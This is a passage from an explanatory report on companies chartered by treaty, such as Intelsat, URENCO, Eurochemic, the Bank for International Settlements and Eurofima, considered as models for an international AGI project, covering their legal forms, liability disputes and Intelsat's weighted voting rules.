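# Companies chartered by treaty, such as Intelsat, URENCO and Eurochemic, as models for an international AI project

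## What is a treaty-chartered company, and why consider one for AI?

A treaty-chartered company is a business that several states create or supervise under a treaty. It has shareholders or other investors, it sells something, and managers run it. The best-known example is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in August 1964 by signing an agreement in Washington. It then operated much more like a business than a diplomatic body. A private American firm called Comsat managed the system and had outside manufacturers compete for contracts. A committee voted on budgets and launches, and heavier users had more votes. National telephone authorities sent calls and television pictures over the satellites and paid for what they used.

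The permanent rules, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, kept this mixture of treaty and trade. Their text, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), commits Intelsat to supplying satellite capacity "on a commercial basis". Each member government, called a Party, could sign the business agreement itself or name a telecommunications body to do so. Whoever signed was the Signatory, which invested money and voted on commercial matters. Signatories supplied capital roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and were later repaid with compensation for the use of their money. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, regardless of how much they had invested. The governments met in an assembly, normally every two years, while a board of around twenty governors represented the investors and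 a permanent executive answered to the board.

An ordinary intergovernmental organisation has no investors of this kind. Writers on AI often propose CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Its member states pay a contribution every year, and a council of national delegates approves the budget and the programme. Nobody owns shares in CERN or expects a return from it. Most intergovernmental bodies work the same way. Judge's *Multinational Business Enterprises*, a 1969 survey for the Union of International Associations, noted that nearly all of them were non-profit, and gave as exceptions Eurochemic, a nuclear fuel company, and Eurofima, which finances trains for European railways. The difference matters most when money is short. An organisation funded by contributions has to go back to its members each year, whereas a company with paying customers has some income that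 no finance ministry has to approve (though its starting capital may still come from public funds).

A private multinational such as Unilever also has shareholders and customers in many countries, but no treaty established it. As Judge explained, it is legally a group of separate companies, each under the law of its own country, which the parent holds together through its shareholdings. Managers can still act quickly across the group. Timberg (1952), in *The Corporation as a Technique of International Administration*, observed that if the management in one country wants a subsidiary in another to open a factory, it needs only a letter or, at most, a shareholders' vote, whereas a government would have to negotiate with another government. But governments have no say in the business beyond what their own national laws give them. Timberg, who worked in the United Nations' Department of Economic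 Affairs, wanted to give governments more say without losing this speed. He proposed that states own companies together, and called such a company an "international govcorp".

### Ownership, management and control of use

Any venture of this kind has to settle who owns it, who runs it, and who controls what its technology may be used for. In an ordinary company, the shareholders hold more or less all of these powers. They own the business, choose the board that appoints its managers, and through them decide, within the law, what it sells and to whom. In a treaty-chartered company, different people can hold these powers, so the owners may not control how the technology is used.

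URENCO most clearly separates ownership from control over how the technology is used. It enriches uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to URENCO, the British and Dutch governments each ultimately hold one third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, hold the rest. Shareholder agreements and the company's constitution set out what the owners and the board may each decide. The governments also supervise the company, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Under the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970, a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees URENCO to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee also considers changes in ownership and transfers of technology, and it meets URENCO's senior managers from time to time.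 The German government therefore supervises the company on equal terms with the other two, although the German shares belong to utilities.

Intelsat's investors owned the system in proportion to their use of it, and Comsat ran it until an executive inside Intelsat took over during the 1970s. The 1971 treaty placed few controls on use. It ruled out military purposes for "specialized" services, such as radio navigation and space research, and required the assembly of governments to authorise those services. It set neither condition for ordinary telephone and television traffic, which was most of the business. Light control was enough because renting a satellite circuit does not give the customer the means to build a weapon or a satellite.

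The separation between managers and governments can also fail. *Corporations in and under International Law* (Seidl-Hohenveldern, 1987), a legal study of "common inter-State enterprises", describes what happened when Eurochemic ran into trouble. The managers, who formally ran the company, saw no option but to wind it up. This was the most important business decision they ever faced, but the governments behind the company overruled them and ordered them to carry on for political reasons. After long negotiations, the governments paid in more than their share of the capital required to avoid a bankruptcy.

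### Five ventures

Governments have used this form, or something close to it, for satellites, nuclear fuel, rockets and air travel. The legal arrangements vary a good deal, and in some of the cases a treaty surrounds the company without creating it. Most of the useful evidence comes from four companies and a group of airlines:

- Intelsat began under provisional rules in 1964 and had satellites serving every inhabited continent by 1969. It dominated international satellite communications for more than a decade, lost ground to rival satellites and undersea cables, and became a private company on 18 July 2001.
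- URENCO followed from the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, and its founders registered it as an English private limited company on 31 August 1971, according to URENCO's annual report for 2022. It still enriches uranium. Some of its shares have changed hands since, but as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) recorded, they had stayed with owners incorporated in the three treaty countries.
- Eurochemic was older than either. Thirteen countries signed its founding convention on 20 December 1957, and Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982) describes it as a joint stock company with its seat at Mol in Belgium. Its business was reprocessing, the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* praises it as a training ground for specialists but concedes that it never brought about a joint European industrial policy, which had been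 much of the point.
- Arianespace, a French company that European space firms and the French space agency founded in 1980, sells launches on the Ariane rockets that European governments paid to develop. For years it was the leading seller of commercial launches, until SpaceX overtook it in the 2010s.
- Several groups of neighbouring countries have shared an airline. Scandinavian Airlines, which took its lasting form in a 1951 agreement, still flies. East African Airways collapsed in 1977, and Air Afrique, which eleven African states founded in 1961, went into liquidation in 2002.

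That sample is too small and mixed to show whether the form works. It includes lasting businesses, a technical success that failed commercially, and a company that did well enough for its members to decide they no longer needed to own it together. Each company's particular arrangements and the market it sold into also matter.

### Why the form appeals to people who think about AI

The fullest case for applying this history to AI is MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match the most capable people at practically all economically valuable mental work. Earlier writers on how countries should organise a joint AGI project had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN. MacAskill and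 Hadshar think both comparisons are incomplete because the Manhattan Project made a weapon and CERN does science, while AGI would probably serve mainly commercial purposes.

Communications satellites in the early 1960s had both commercial and strategic value. Telephone companies expected large profits from them. The American government saw a chance to beat the Soviet Union to a visible technical achievement and to win influence in developing countries, and its armed forces wanted reliable links to remote places. Satellites were also expensive, though not by current AI standards. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money. MacAskill and Hadshar expect advanced AI to combine the same features on a larger scale, with more important military uses than satellites had. They suggest that its need for energy and capital may lead governments to get involved.

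A treaty-chartered company has some answer to each of these pressures. Because the product is commercial, customers can cover running costs and investors can hope for a return, which gives countries a reason to join other than goodwill. Because the product is strategic, governments get a treaty, with whatever limits on the product's use they can agree on. Many members can share the expense in proportion to how much each expects to use the system. An ordinary council of governments would find selling the product awkward, and a private firm would offer foreign governments very little say. MacAskill and Hadshar want Intelsat to be considered as one possible model for an international AGI project, but they do not claim that such a project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

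The other attraction is speed, and much of the argument depends on it. AI develops quickly, and international bodies have a reputation for moving slowly. In 1962 the American government chose to negotiate Intelsat with a small group of allies rather than through the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would drag out talks there. MacAskill and Hadshar point to how quickly Intelsat then took shape. The United States had held no talks with other countries before its Communications Satellite Act of August 1962. The agreement was reached two years later, the first satellite was launched in April 1965, and coverage extended to all the continents in 1969. They argue that if AGI may be only a few years off, a form that countries can set up in two years has an obvious advantage over one that takes ten.

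However, these dates show how fast governments can found such a company, which is different from how fast the company makes decisions once it exists. They also slightly overstate the treaty's role. Comsat, a private American firm, had ordered the first satellite before the governments signed, so it deserves much of the credit for the 1965 launch. Intelsat's members later took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973, to replace the provisional rules with permanent ones, with many more countries involved.

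Timberg argued in 1952 that a company also decides faster in its daily work, and people still rely on roughly his reasoning. Diplomats negotiate over what each country will do separately, and have to consult their capitals whenever the other side makes a new proposal. The staff of a jointly owned company get their authority at the outset, when the founders define its purpose, and can then act within it. They also work for the company, not a foreign ministry. This is plausible, but Timberg had hardly any evidence. His test case, the European Coal and Steel Community (the forerunner of the European Union), had no shareholders, sold nothing, and was too new to have a record. He admitted that it might not fulfil the hopes expressed in its treaty.

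To reassure governments that a shared company would not erode their sovereignty, Timberg stressed that they would grant it limited purposes for a limited time, continue to supervise it, and keep the right to revoke its charter. These conditions are sensible, and few states would sign without something like them, but each also gives governments a way to bring their disagreements back into the company. Seidl-Hohenveldern goes further, arguing that partner states acting together can generally set aside even the company's own rules for changing its statute.

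Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*, a statement to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, reported that by the 1990s decision-makers at Intelsat, the example that AI writers admire most, found its intergovernmental procedures cumbersome. They worried that they could not respond to the market as quickly as private satellite firms, which was one of their reasons for wanting to privatise. They had these concerns even though Intelsat had had investors, customers and a board for decades. The central question about treaty-chartered companies, for AI as much as for satellites, is therefore whether they can act faster than the governments that own them even when those governments disagree.

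## In what legal forms can states own a company together?

The legal form of a company owned by several states partly determines how easily their governments can bring their disagreements into it. The form also affects which law applies to the company, who can rewrite its statutes (its internal constitution), whether customers can sue it, and who pays its debts if it fails. States have used four main forms, which differ mostly in how much they rely on international law rather than the law of one country.

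| Form | Example | Governing law |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation that a treaty creates directly | Intelsat | The treaty and general international law |
| A share company whose statutes form an annex to a convention | Eurofima | The convention and the statutes, with the host country's law filling the gaps |
| A company under ordinary national law, with a treaty to supervise it | URENCO | English company law |
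| A national company that governments back by declaration | Arianespace | French company law |

The boundaries are not sharp. One of the oldest examples, the Bank for International Settlements, has features of both Intelsat and Eurofima.

### Organisations that a treaty creates directly

Intelsat is the simplest case. Under the United Nations text of its treaty, it had legal personality, so it could own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Each member government had to make this effective in its domestic law, and Intelsat did not have to register as a company anywhere. The treaty also exempted it from national income tax in member countries. Two-thirds of the governments voting in the assembly had to approve any amendment to the treaty, and enough of them then had to ratify it. Any member government could withdraw from the treaty.

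In 1930 Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan wanted a bank to manage German reparations after the First World War and to help central banks work together. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements Arbitration Partial Award* of 2002, some of the governments doubted whether a treaty could create a share company under international law, and whether anyone would recognise it. They therefore made a treaty with Switzerland, where the bank would be based, in which Switzerland promised to grant it a charter. The resulting Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is formally a company limited by shares, but very little Swiss law applies to it.

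The founding documents in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019) separate the bank almost completely from national law. Its statutes stay valid even where they contradict present or future Swiss law. The bank pays no tax on its capital, reserves or profits, and Switzerland may not seize its assets even in wartime. Courts generally cannot hear a case against it. The main exception is for customers' claims over banking or financial transactions, unless the contract provides for arbitration. People who are harmed by the bank but have no contract with it usually cannot sue, unless the bank waives its immunity or one of its vehicles caused the harm in Switzerland.

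Two-thirds of the board and a majority of the general meeting can amend most of the statutes of the Bank for International Settlements. Changing twelve of the articles, including those on the bank's purpose, capital and seat, also requires a Swiss law, and Switzerland has promised not to approve such changes without the consent of the other signatory governments. Shareholders can transfer their shares only with the consent of the bank and of the central bank through which the shares were originally issued.

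The bank can also force shareholders out. Private investors held some of its shares, but only the central banks have votes. In January 2001 the bank amended its statutes to buy out all the private investors compulsorily at 16,000 Swiss francs a share. One investor argued that this change required the stricter procedure for amending protected articles. The arbitrators upheld the buy-out but rejected the bank's price, setting compensation at a proportionate share of its net assets, less 30 per cent (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003). The official members of such a company may therefore be able to remove private investors by a vote, leaving them able to contest only the price effectively.

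### Share companies with statutes in a convention

Fourteen governments signed the convention on Eurofima, a railway finance company, in Bern on 20 October 1955, and their national railways became the shareholders. The convention and the company's statutes, both reproduced in the Dutch treaty gazette (*Verdrag nopens de oprichting van de „Eurofima"*, Tractatenblad, 1956), govern the company. Swiss law applies to matters they don't cover, and the statutes override any Swiss law that conflicts with them, as at the BIS.

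In other respects Eurofima is closer to an ordinary company. The convention gives it no immunity from lawsuits, and Swiss courts can hear disputes over its contracts with the railways when Swiss law governs them. Its tax privileges are narrower too. Switzerland exempted it from several taxes, including those on its income and on issuing shares. The other governments promised only that a railway buying trains through Eurofima would pay no more tax than if it had bought them directly.

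Shareholders with seven-tenths of the capital can amend the company's statutes. Changes to its purpose, lifespan, seat or guarantees also need the agreement of every government with a shareholder railway, while changes to its capital or the distribution of profits need only the Swiss government's agreement. A government that does not object within three months is taken to agree, which is sensible because it stops slow ministries from holding the company up.

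Leaving Eurofima takes longer, because a railway needs the general meeting's approval to transfer its shares and may normally transfer them only to another shareholder. Its government can leave the convention with three months' notice, but only once no railway from that country is a shareholder, and it remains bound by the guarantees it gave for the railway's earlier commitments. Switzerland must also wait until the company has moved its seat abroad. These restrictions have not deterred members. The statutes gave Eurofima a life of fifty years, yet the Railway Gazette's *European Company for the Financing of Railroad Rolling Stock* lists 25 member states and 26 shareholders.

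Eurochemic took the same form. By its own account, the governments of the Netherlands and Turkey left in 1975 and 1980, while the company still existed. The founders of Air Afrique used a similar form.

Detailed written rules bind the founding states less tightly than they appear to. In a 1956 treaty, France and West Germany set up a joint company, Saarlor, for 25 years. When the term ended in 1981, the two governments kept the company going without amending the treaty. Two German writers thought that Saarlor's organs could decide this with the governments' approval. Seidl-Hohenveldern suspected that the organs had exceeded their powers, and would have preferred an amendment. However, no party to the treaty had an interest in stopping the extension.

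### National companies with governments around them

Three governments supervise URENCO under the Treaty of Almelo, but in law it is mostly like any other English company. It pays tax, it can sue and be sued, and its shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. The shareholders can change its constitution by the majority that company law and their own agreements require. A shareholder leaves by selling its shares, although the governments have a say in who may buy them.

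European governments support Arianespace through a still lighter instrument, a 1980 declaration in which they agreed that the company should build and sell the Ariane rocket. The declaration set out what governments would do for Arianespace but created no new legal person, so French law governs the company's taxes, lawsuits, statutes and share sales. A government's support for the rocket and a shareholder's stake in the company are separate, so either can end without the other.

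These forms are familiar. Banks and suppliers know what an English or French company is, and founders do not have to negotiate rules for every eventuality. The disadvantage is that one partner can change the law that governs the company. Switzerland gave up that power over the BIS by treaty, but Britain made no comparable promise to exempt URENCO from future English company law.

The host government can also prevent the company from performing its contracts. Seidl-Hohenveldern discusses Rolimpex, a Polish state company that had agreed to export sugar. After a bad harvest, the Polish authorities refused it a licence. When the buyer sued in England, the House of Lords accepted the refusal as an event outside the company's control, so Rolimpex owed nothing, although it might have bought the sugar elsewhere at a higher price. The judges left open a different result where a government acts purely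 to free its own company from a contract, but a customer would find this hard to prove. French judges were stricter with Air France and would not let it use obstruction by the state that controlled it as an excuse.

Both cases concern companies owned by a single state. If several states owned the company, the host state might ban an export that all the other owners wanted, and the customer could still have no remedy. A company exempt from the host's law would be better protected if its treaty covered export bans, as the BIS charter does for gold and currency.

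### Is this a separate kind of legal body?

Lawyers have disagreed since the 1940s about the legal form of companies that states own together. Wolfgang Friedmann wrote about "international public corporations" in 1943, drawing on the public corporations that governments already ran at home. Timberg's "international govcorp" of 1952 was a similar idea. In 1959 Angelo Sereni lectured at the Hague Academy of International Law on how international economic institutions fit into national law. H. T. Adam's 1965 book treated such bodies as specialised international organisations, and Carlos Fligler's 1967 study for the World Bank called them "multinational public enterprises". Seidl-Hohenveldern preferred the term "common inter-State enterprises" and discussed these separately from "international organizations proper".

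Scholars disagree about which law governs such a company. According to Seidl-Hohenveldern, Adam held that the founding treaty, together with general international law, plays the role that national law plays for an ordinary company, so a court should not treat the enterprise as a local one. Seidl-Hohenveldern himself thought that states could found an enterprise under either national or international law. An enterprise founded under a partner state's law has that state's nationality, and the state can take up its case when another country mistreats it. An enterprise founded under international law has no nationality, much like a stateless person, so he proposed looking past the company to its owners and letting each state protect its own share.

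First Eagle, an investment fund with shares in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argued in arbitration that a business with private shareholders that did ordinary banking could not be an international organisation. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal disagreed. It found that the BIS was one of a kind but still an international organisation, because governments had founded it by treaty for public purposes, and that making a profit did not change this. However, the tribunal rejected the bank's claim that it had exercised "sovereign powers" when it recalled the shares, because only states have such powers.

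After this ruling, a separate legal category seems less necessary, at least for the BIS. A body can have shares and profits and still be an international organisation, while URENCO is an English company regardless of how writers classify it. The category is somewhat useful where the founding documents leave gaps, but the founders of the BIS and Eurofima settled the rules on tax, lawsuits and amendments in those documents.

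### Who pays when the venture fails?

The label might matter most when the treaty does not settle who is liable for the company's debts. Under national law, shareholders in an ordinary limited company can lose only what they invested, but international law has no company statute. Adam concluded that in that case the member states are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor could pursue any one of them for the whole debt, at least if the enterprise itself failed to pay. Ibrahim Shihata, writing in 1969, thought this went too far. He argued that the absence of a rule limiting liability does not prove that liability is unlimited, and that the answer depends on what the founders intended and how far outsiders knew of it. He expected the result to be closer to limited liability.

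Seidl-Hohenveldern's view was closer to Adam's, partly because governments had covered the losses of both Eurochemic and a failed management school in Milan. He thought they behaved as if they had more than a moral duty to pay. But another of his examples weakens this inference. Gerling, a German insurance company, settled the debts of the Herstatt Bank under public pressure, though company law would ordinarily have shielded it as a shareholder. Governments are at least as sensitive to such pressure as insurers, so their payments do not show that they owed the money.

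The question came before judges and arbitrators after two failures. The International Tin Council was a treaty organisation of producing and consuming countries. It had no shareholders, but it traded on a commercial scale. It was meant to steady the price of tin by buying when the price fell and selling when it rose. Eventually the purchases became so expensive that the governments refused to provide more money. On 24 October 1985 the manager of the tin stock announced that he could not meet his commitments, and the London Metal Exchange closed its tin market the same day. Metal brokers and banks that had lent to the Council sued it and its members in England.

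The creditors argued that the Council was merely the members trading under a collective name, that it had acted as their agent, and that international law made members liable for its debts. They also asked for a receiver to pursue the members on the Council's behalf. A majority of the Court of Appeal rejected the claims in 1988. But according to the summary of *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the member states would have had no immunity if the creditors had shown them to be liable, because the tin contracts were commercial transactions.

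In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Commonwealth of Australia* (1989), the House of Lords dismissed all the creditors' appeals. A British order of 1972 had given the International Tin Council the legal capacities of a corporation, so in English law the Council was a separate person and was itself the party to its contracts. The judges also found no general rule of international law that made members jointly and severally liable unless the treaty excluded such liability. Appointing a receiver would not have helped the creditors, because English courts could not enforce rights that existed only between states under a treaty. *Maclaine Watson & Co. Ltd v International Tin Council*, a casebook chapter on the ruling, ranks it among the most authoritative precedents on members' liability. The members nevertheless settled in 1990 for £182.5 million, far less than the creditors had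 claimed.

The other failure, the Arab Organization for Industrialization, was closer to a company. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded it in 1975 to build up an Arab arms industry, and in 1978 it arranged with Westland, a British manufacturer, to produce helicopters. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the other three states pulled out and declared the organisation at an end, but Egypt kept it going alone. Westland took the organisation and all four states to arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

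In an interim award in 1984, the arbitrators ruled that the four states were bound by the organisation's arbitration clause and could be liable for its obligations. The founding documents did not exclude the states' liability, and the arbitrators thought that those who do business are generally answerable for the consequences. This was essentially Adam's position. Egypt challenged the award in the Swiss courts, and in 1988 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the organisation was legally independent of its founders, so its signature on the contract did not commit Egypt to arbitrate.

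Both national courts thus treated the organisation as a separate person, but the House of Lords was ruling on debts and relied heavily on English law, while the Swiss court was ruling on who had agreed to arbitration. Courts elsewhere could still reason differently. Rosalyn Higgins, reporting to the Institute of International Law, noted that creditors face a further obstacle, because a member state may claim immunity before a court considers whether it is liable. In 1995 the Institute, a private body of scholars and judges, adopted a resolution stating that membership alone does not generally make states liable.

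Careful founders settle who is liable for the company's debts in advance, so that judges don't have to. The BIS statutes limit each shareholder's liability to the nominal value of its shares. Eurofima was to borrow most of its money, and lenders wanted to know who would cover its debts. Its shareholders therefore guarantee its financing contracts, each up to the amount of its stake. The governments guarantee what their own railways owe the company, unless national law already makes the state responsible. Because guarantors have good reason to watch what the company borrows, loans face stricter controls than most other decisions. Under the statutes in the Tractatenblad, the general meeting sets a ceiling on loans and three-quarters of the board must approve each one, while most other board decisions need only a simple majority.

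## Who decided at Intelsat, and how were votes counted?

Eurofima's three-quarters rule for loans is a simple way to protect the smaller owners of a shared company. Intelsat needed more elaborate rules because its founders expected one member to use the satellites more than all the others combined and to pay for most of the system. The governments' interim arrangements of 1964 gave the American member 61 per cent of the votes at the start, and the others could not pass anything against its wishes. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes and let the others overrule the largest member if nearly all of them agreed.

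### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the system alone. It had launched the first communications satellite, SCORE, in 1958, and in the early 1960s none of its allies could put a satellite into orbit. Investors applied for more Comsat shares than the company had to sell, so money was not an obstacle. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the allies put no substantial pressure on the United States to share the project. President Kennedy announced the plan for a global system in May 1961, in the same speech in which he promised a moon landing.

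The US government wanted to win prestige and influence in developing countries, and it also wanted to avoid a satellite system owned by AT&T. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and carried almost all international calls from the United States. In the summer of 1960 it told the federal regulator that it planned a worldwide satellite system. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. The company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries, because most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe.

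The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler and possibly portable ground stations. The State Department did not want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments over something so important.

The United States also needed other countries' consent, though not their technology. Satellites use radio frequencies, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated them. Each country also had to build a ground station or let someone else build one on its territory.

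US officials disagreed in 1961 about who should own the American part of the system. The Defense Department favoured private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership, which it thought would look better abroad and would let it handle the negotiations. The Justice Department also leaned towards public ownership because it worried about monopoly. They settled on a private company that Congress would create and the government could influence.

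The Communications Satellite Act became law on 31 August 1962 (*International Satellite Communications and the Law*, McGill Law Journal), and Comsat was created on 1 February 1963. According to COMSAT (1978), the company's own history of its first fifteen years, Comsat's task was to establish a global commercial system with organisations in other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half the shares and the public the other half. Each group had six seats on a board of fifteen, and the President appointed the other three directors. AT&T could therefore invest in Comsat without controlling it.

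### Two years of negotiation

Britain and Canada asked for the first talks, which took place in September 1962. European governments then spent much of 1963 discussing among themselves whether to join and on what terms. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that European technology was not advanced enough, and decided to bargain as a bloc instead. In February 1964 they met the Americans in Rome. The United States insisted that Canada, Japan and Australia also take part, as a counterweight to the Europeans.

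The last conference opened in Washington on 21 July 1964. By 20 August eleven states had signed, according to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of possible agreements on power satellites. In the two years between the Act and the signing, the Europeans therefore spent more than a year mostly working out a common position, and the joint bargaining took about six months.

The governments finished so quickly partly because they postponed the hardest question, how to run the system permanently. American negotiators expected to lose bargaining power as their technological lead shrank. They accepted a promise of new rules later in return for favourable rules at once. The first years mattered most to them because Intelsat would choose the type of satellite then.

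### The 1964 rules

The founding governments signed the main Agreement, and on the same day their Signatories signed a more commercial Special Agreement. Comsat signed for the United States, the Postmaster General for Britain and the Deutsche Bundespost for West Germany, while the French government signed for itself. The Signatories owned the satellites directly, in proportion to what each had paid. They sat on an Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which decided what to build and how much to spend.

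A Signatory's quota determined its share of the costs and its number of votes. The founders based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because it included calls to places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A Signatory with at least 1.5 per cent had its own seat on the committee. Smaller Signatories could combine their quotas to reach 1.5 per cent and share a seat.

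The United States initially held 61.0 per cent, followed by Britain with 8.4 and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. The Vatican had 0.05. These figures come from the annex printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1 per cent, which seems to be a slip, since the annex has 61.0 in both English and French and the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 only with that figure.

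The difference matters because every existing quota shrank in proportion when a country joined. The original quotas of all newcomers together could not exceed 17 per cent, so the founders would always keep at least 83 per cent between them. With a starting quota of 61, the American share could fall to 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, which is close to the floor of 50.5 that MacAskill and Hadshar report. With a starting quota of 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, just below a majority. Comsat's quota could otherwise shrink only if Comsat declined to pay its part of any additional contributions, as any Signatory could.

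| Signatories | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took all 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European Signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to seek unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so Comsat could win alone. But Comsat could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required the members present to have together at least 8.5 more votes than the member with the most votes.

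For fourteen kinds of decision, the supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. In 1964 this meant Comsat's 61 plus 12.5 from others. The list covered:

- the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches;
- general standards for ground stations, the charges to users and adjustments to the accounts;
- quotas for new signatories, the financial terms for countries that joined later, and the terms of withdrawal;
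- calls for additional money, proposed amendments to the Special Agreement, the committee's own procedure and Comsat's pay as manager.

The list left out some important matters, such as approving individual ground stations and allotting satellite capacity. The committee decided these by ordinary majority, so in principle Comsat could have settled them alone.

Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them. If they all supported Comsat on one of the fourteen matters, Comsat still needed 4 votes from Europe. Britain, France and West Germany, the largest European members, each had enough votes to supply these, so the Europeans could block a decision only if all three withheld their support.

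On a few matters, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could no longer block a decision by themselves. They could still block it if any one of the three joined them, even Japan, which had 2 votes.

This fallback covered only the choice of satellite type for the first global network, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first satellites and that network. Decisions on later improvements, on charges and on Comsat's pay always needed the full 12.5. The founders had put the time limit on the decisions where delay would have hurt the Americans most.

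The thresholds stayed fixed as membership grew, which weakened the say that the voting rule had seemed to guarantee Europe in 1964. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent, they could, with Canada, Australia and Japan, supply all 12.5 votes that Comsat needed. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent, they could do so without help from any founder. They would not always have voted with the United States. The Europeans also had some control over the newcomers' share at the start, since the quotas of new signatories were among the fourteen matters.

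### Comsat as manager

As manager, Comsat prepared the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose most contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. It then cast 61 per cent of the votes on many of the same matters. The interim rules had no procedure for replacing it, so the other members could not dismiss it without a new treaty.

The other Signatories did have some protection. The committee set the policies that Comsat had to follow and approved every contract above $500,000. Other Signatories could nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, and the committee chose among the nominees with Comsat's agreement. Approving Comsat's pay also required the 12.5 extra votes, so Comsat could not set its own fee.

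The founders also kept industrial politics fairly limited. The manager had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among members, roughly according to their quotas, only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. A weak national supplier therefore had no claim to a contract just because its government had joined. Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, so European firms that won few contracts could still learn something from the work.

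Each Signatory paid its quota of the capital costs, which the founders estimated at $200 million. The quotas came to $122 million for Comsat, $16.8 million for Britain and $100,000 for the Vatican. If the total was going to exceed $300 million, the Signatories had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide. A Signatory that paid late owed 6 per cent interest and lost its rights after three months.

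Customers then paid for each unit of satellite capacity. The committee set the price to cover running costs, repay the capital over time and provide a return on it. The repayments and return went to the Signatories in proportion to their quotas. If revenue did not cover the running costs, the Signatories had to make up the difference in the same proportions.

### Renegotiating the rules, 1969 to 1971

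The interim Agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the governments hoped to have new rules in force a year later. But the interim rules continued until new ones replaced them, so a delay kept the United States in its favourable position. MacAskill and Hadshar report that the Americans wanted to extend the interim period for as long as possible.

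In October 1967 the United States proposed to keep most of Intelsat's existing structure, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American government paper for the 1969 conference. The plan provided for a governing body of about eighteen members, an annual assembly that would review the work but have little importance, and Comsat as manager "at least for the present".

The first conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969. The delegates could not agree on a plan, so they set up a committee that met three times that year to narrow the alternatives. A second conference in early 1970 made progress after Japan and Australia submitted a compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year turning the compromise into a draft. The final conference began on 14 April 1971 and approved the text in May. Governments could sign from 20 August 1971, seven years after the interim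 Agreement.

Under the United Nations text, the new treaty could take effect only after two-thirds of the governments in the interim arrangements had joined, and those governments or their Signatories had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept the treaty from taking effect by not joining. Draft articles in the *Comsat Memoranda* (1969) required 80 per cent of the quotas instead, which would have let a much smaller group of dissatisfied members delay the treaty. The new treaty took effect on 12 February 1973.

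The United States therefore accepted a treaty that ended its majority, although it could have blocked it. When it made the bargain in 1964, it had expected to lose influence over time. By 1971 its main aims were secure, since Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites and covered the world with them.

### Governments, Signatories and the board

Under the definitive agreements, Intelsat owned the satellites and had four main organs, which voted in different ways. In the Assembly of Parties, each government had one vote, and important decisions needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Assembly was the principal organ under the treaty, but much of its work was considering reports and making recommendations. It could make binding decisions on matters such as treaty amendments, specialised services and the withdrawal of a government, but it could not choose a satellite or approve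 a contract.

The Meeting of Signatories brought together all the investors, normally once a year, and each had one vote. It decided whether to raise the limit on Intelsat's capital. On the board's recommendation, it also made general rules on charges, ground stations and the allotment of capacity.

The Board of Governors took the main business decisions, with votes weighted by use of the system. It met at least four times a year and supervised the executive, which was later headed by a Director General. The Assembly had a say in appointing the Director General and organising the executive. Comsat, the American investor and largest owner, managed the company until 1979.

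The treaty also barred each organ from delaying or interfering with another's powers. In principle, governments meeting in the Assembly could not block a purchase by the Governors. This protected the Governors only partly, because many Signatories were government departments. A ministry that ran its country's telephones could take instructions from its government and follow them on the board, where it was represented as an investor. The treaty left relations between a government and its Signatory to national law.

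### How investment followed use

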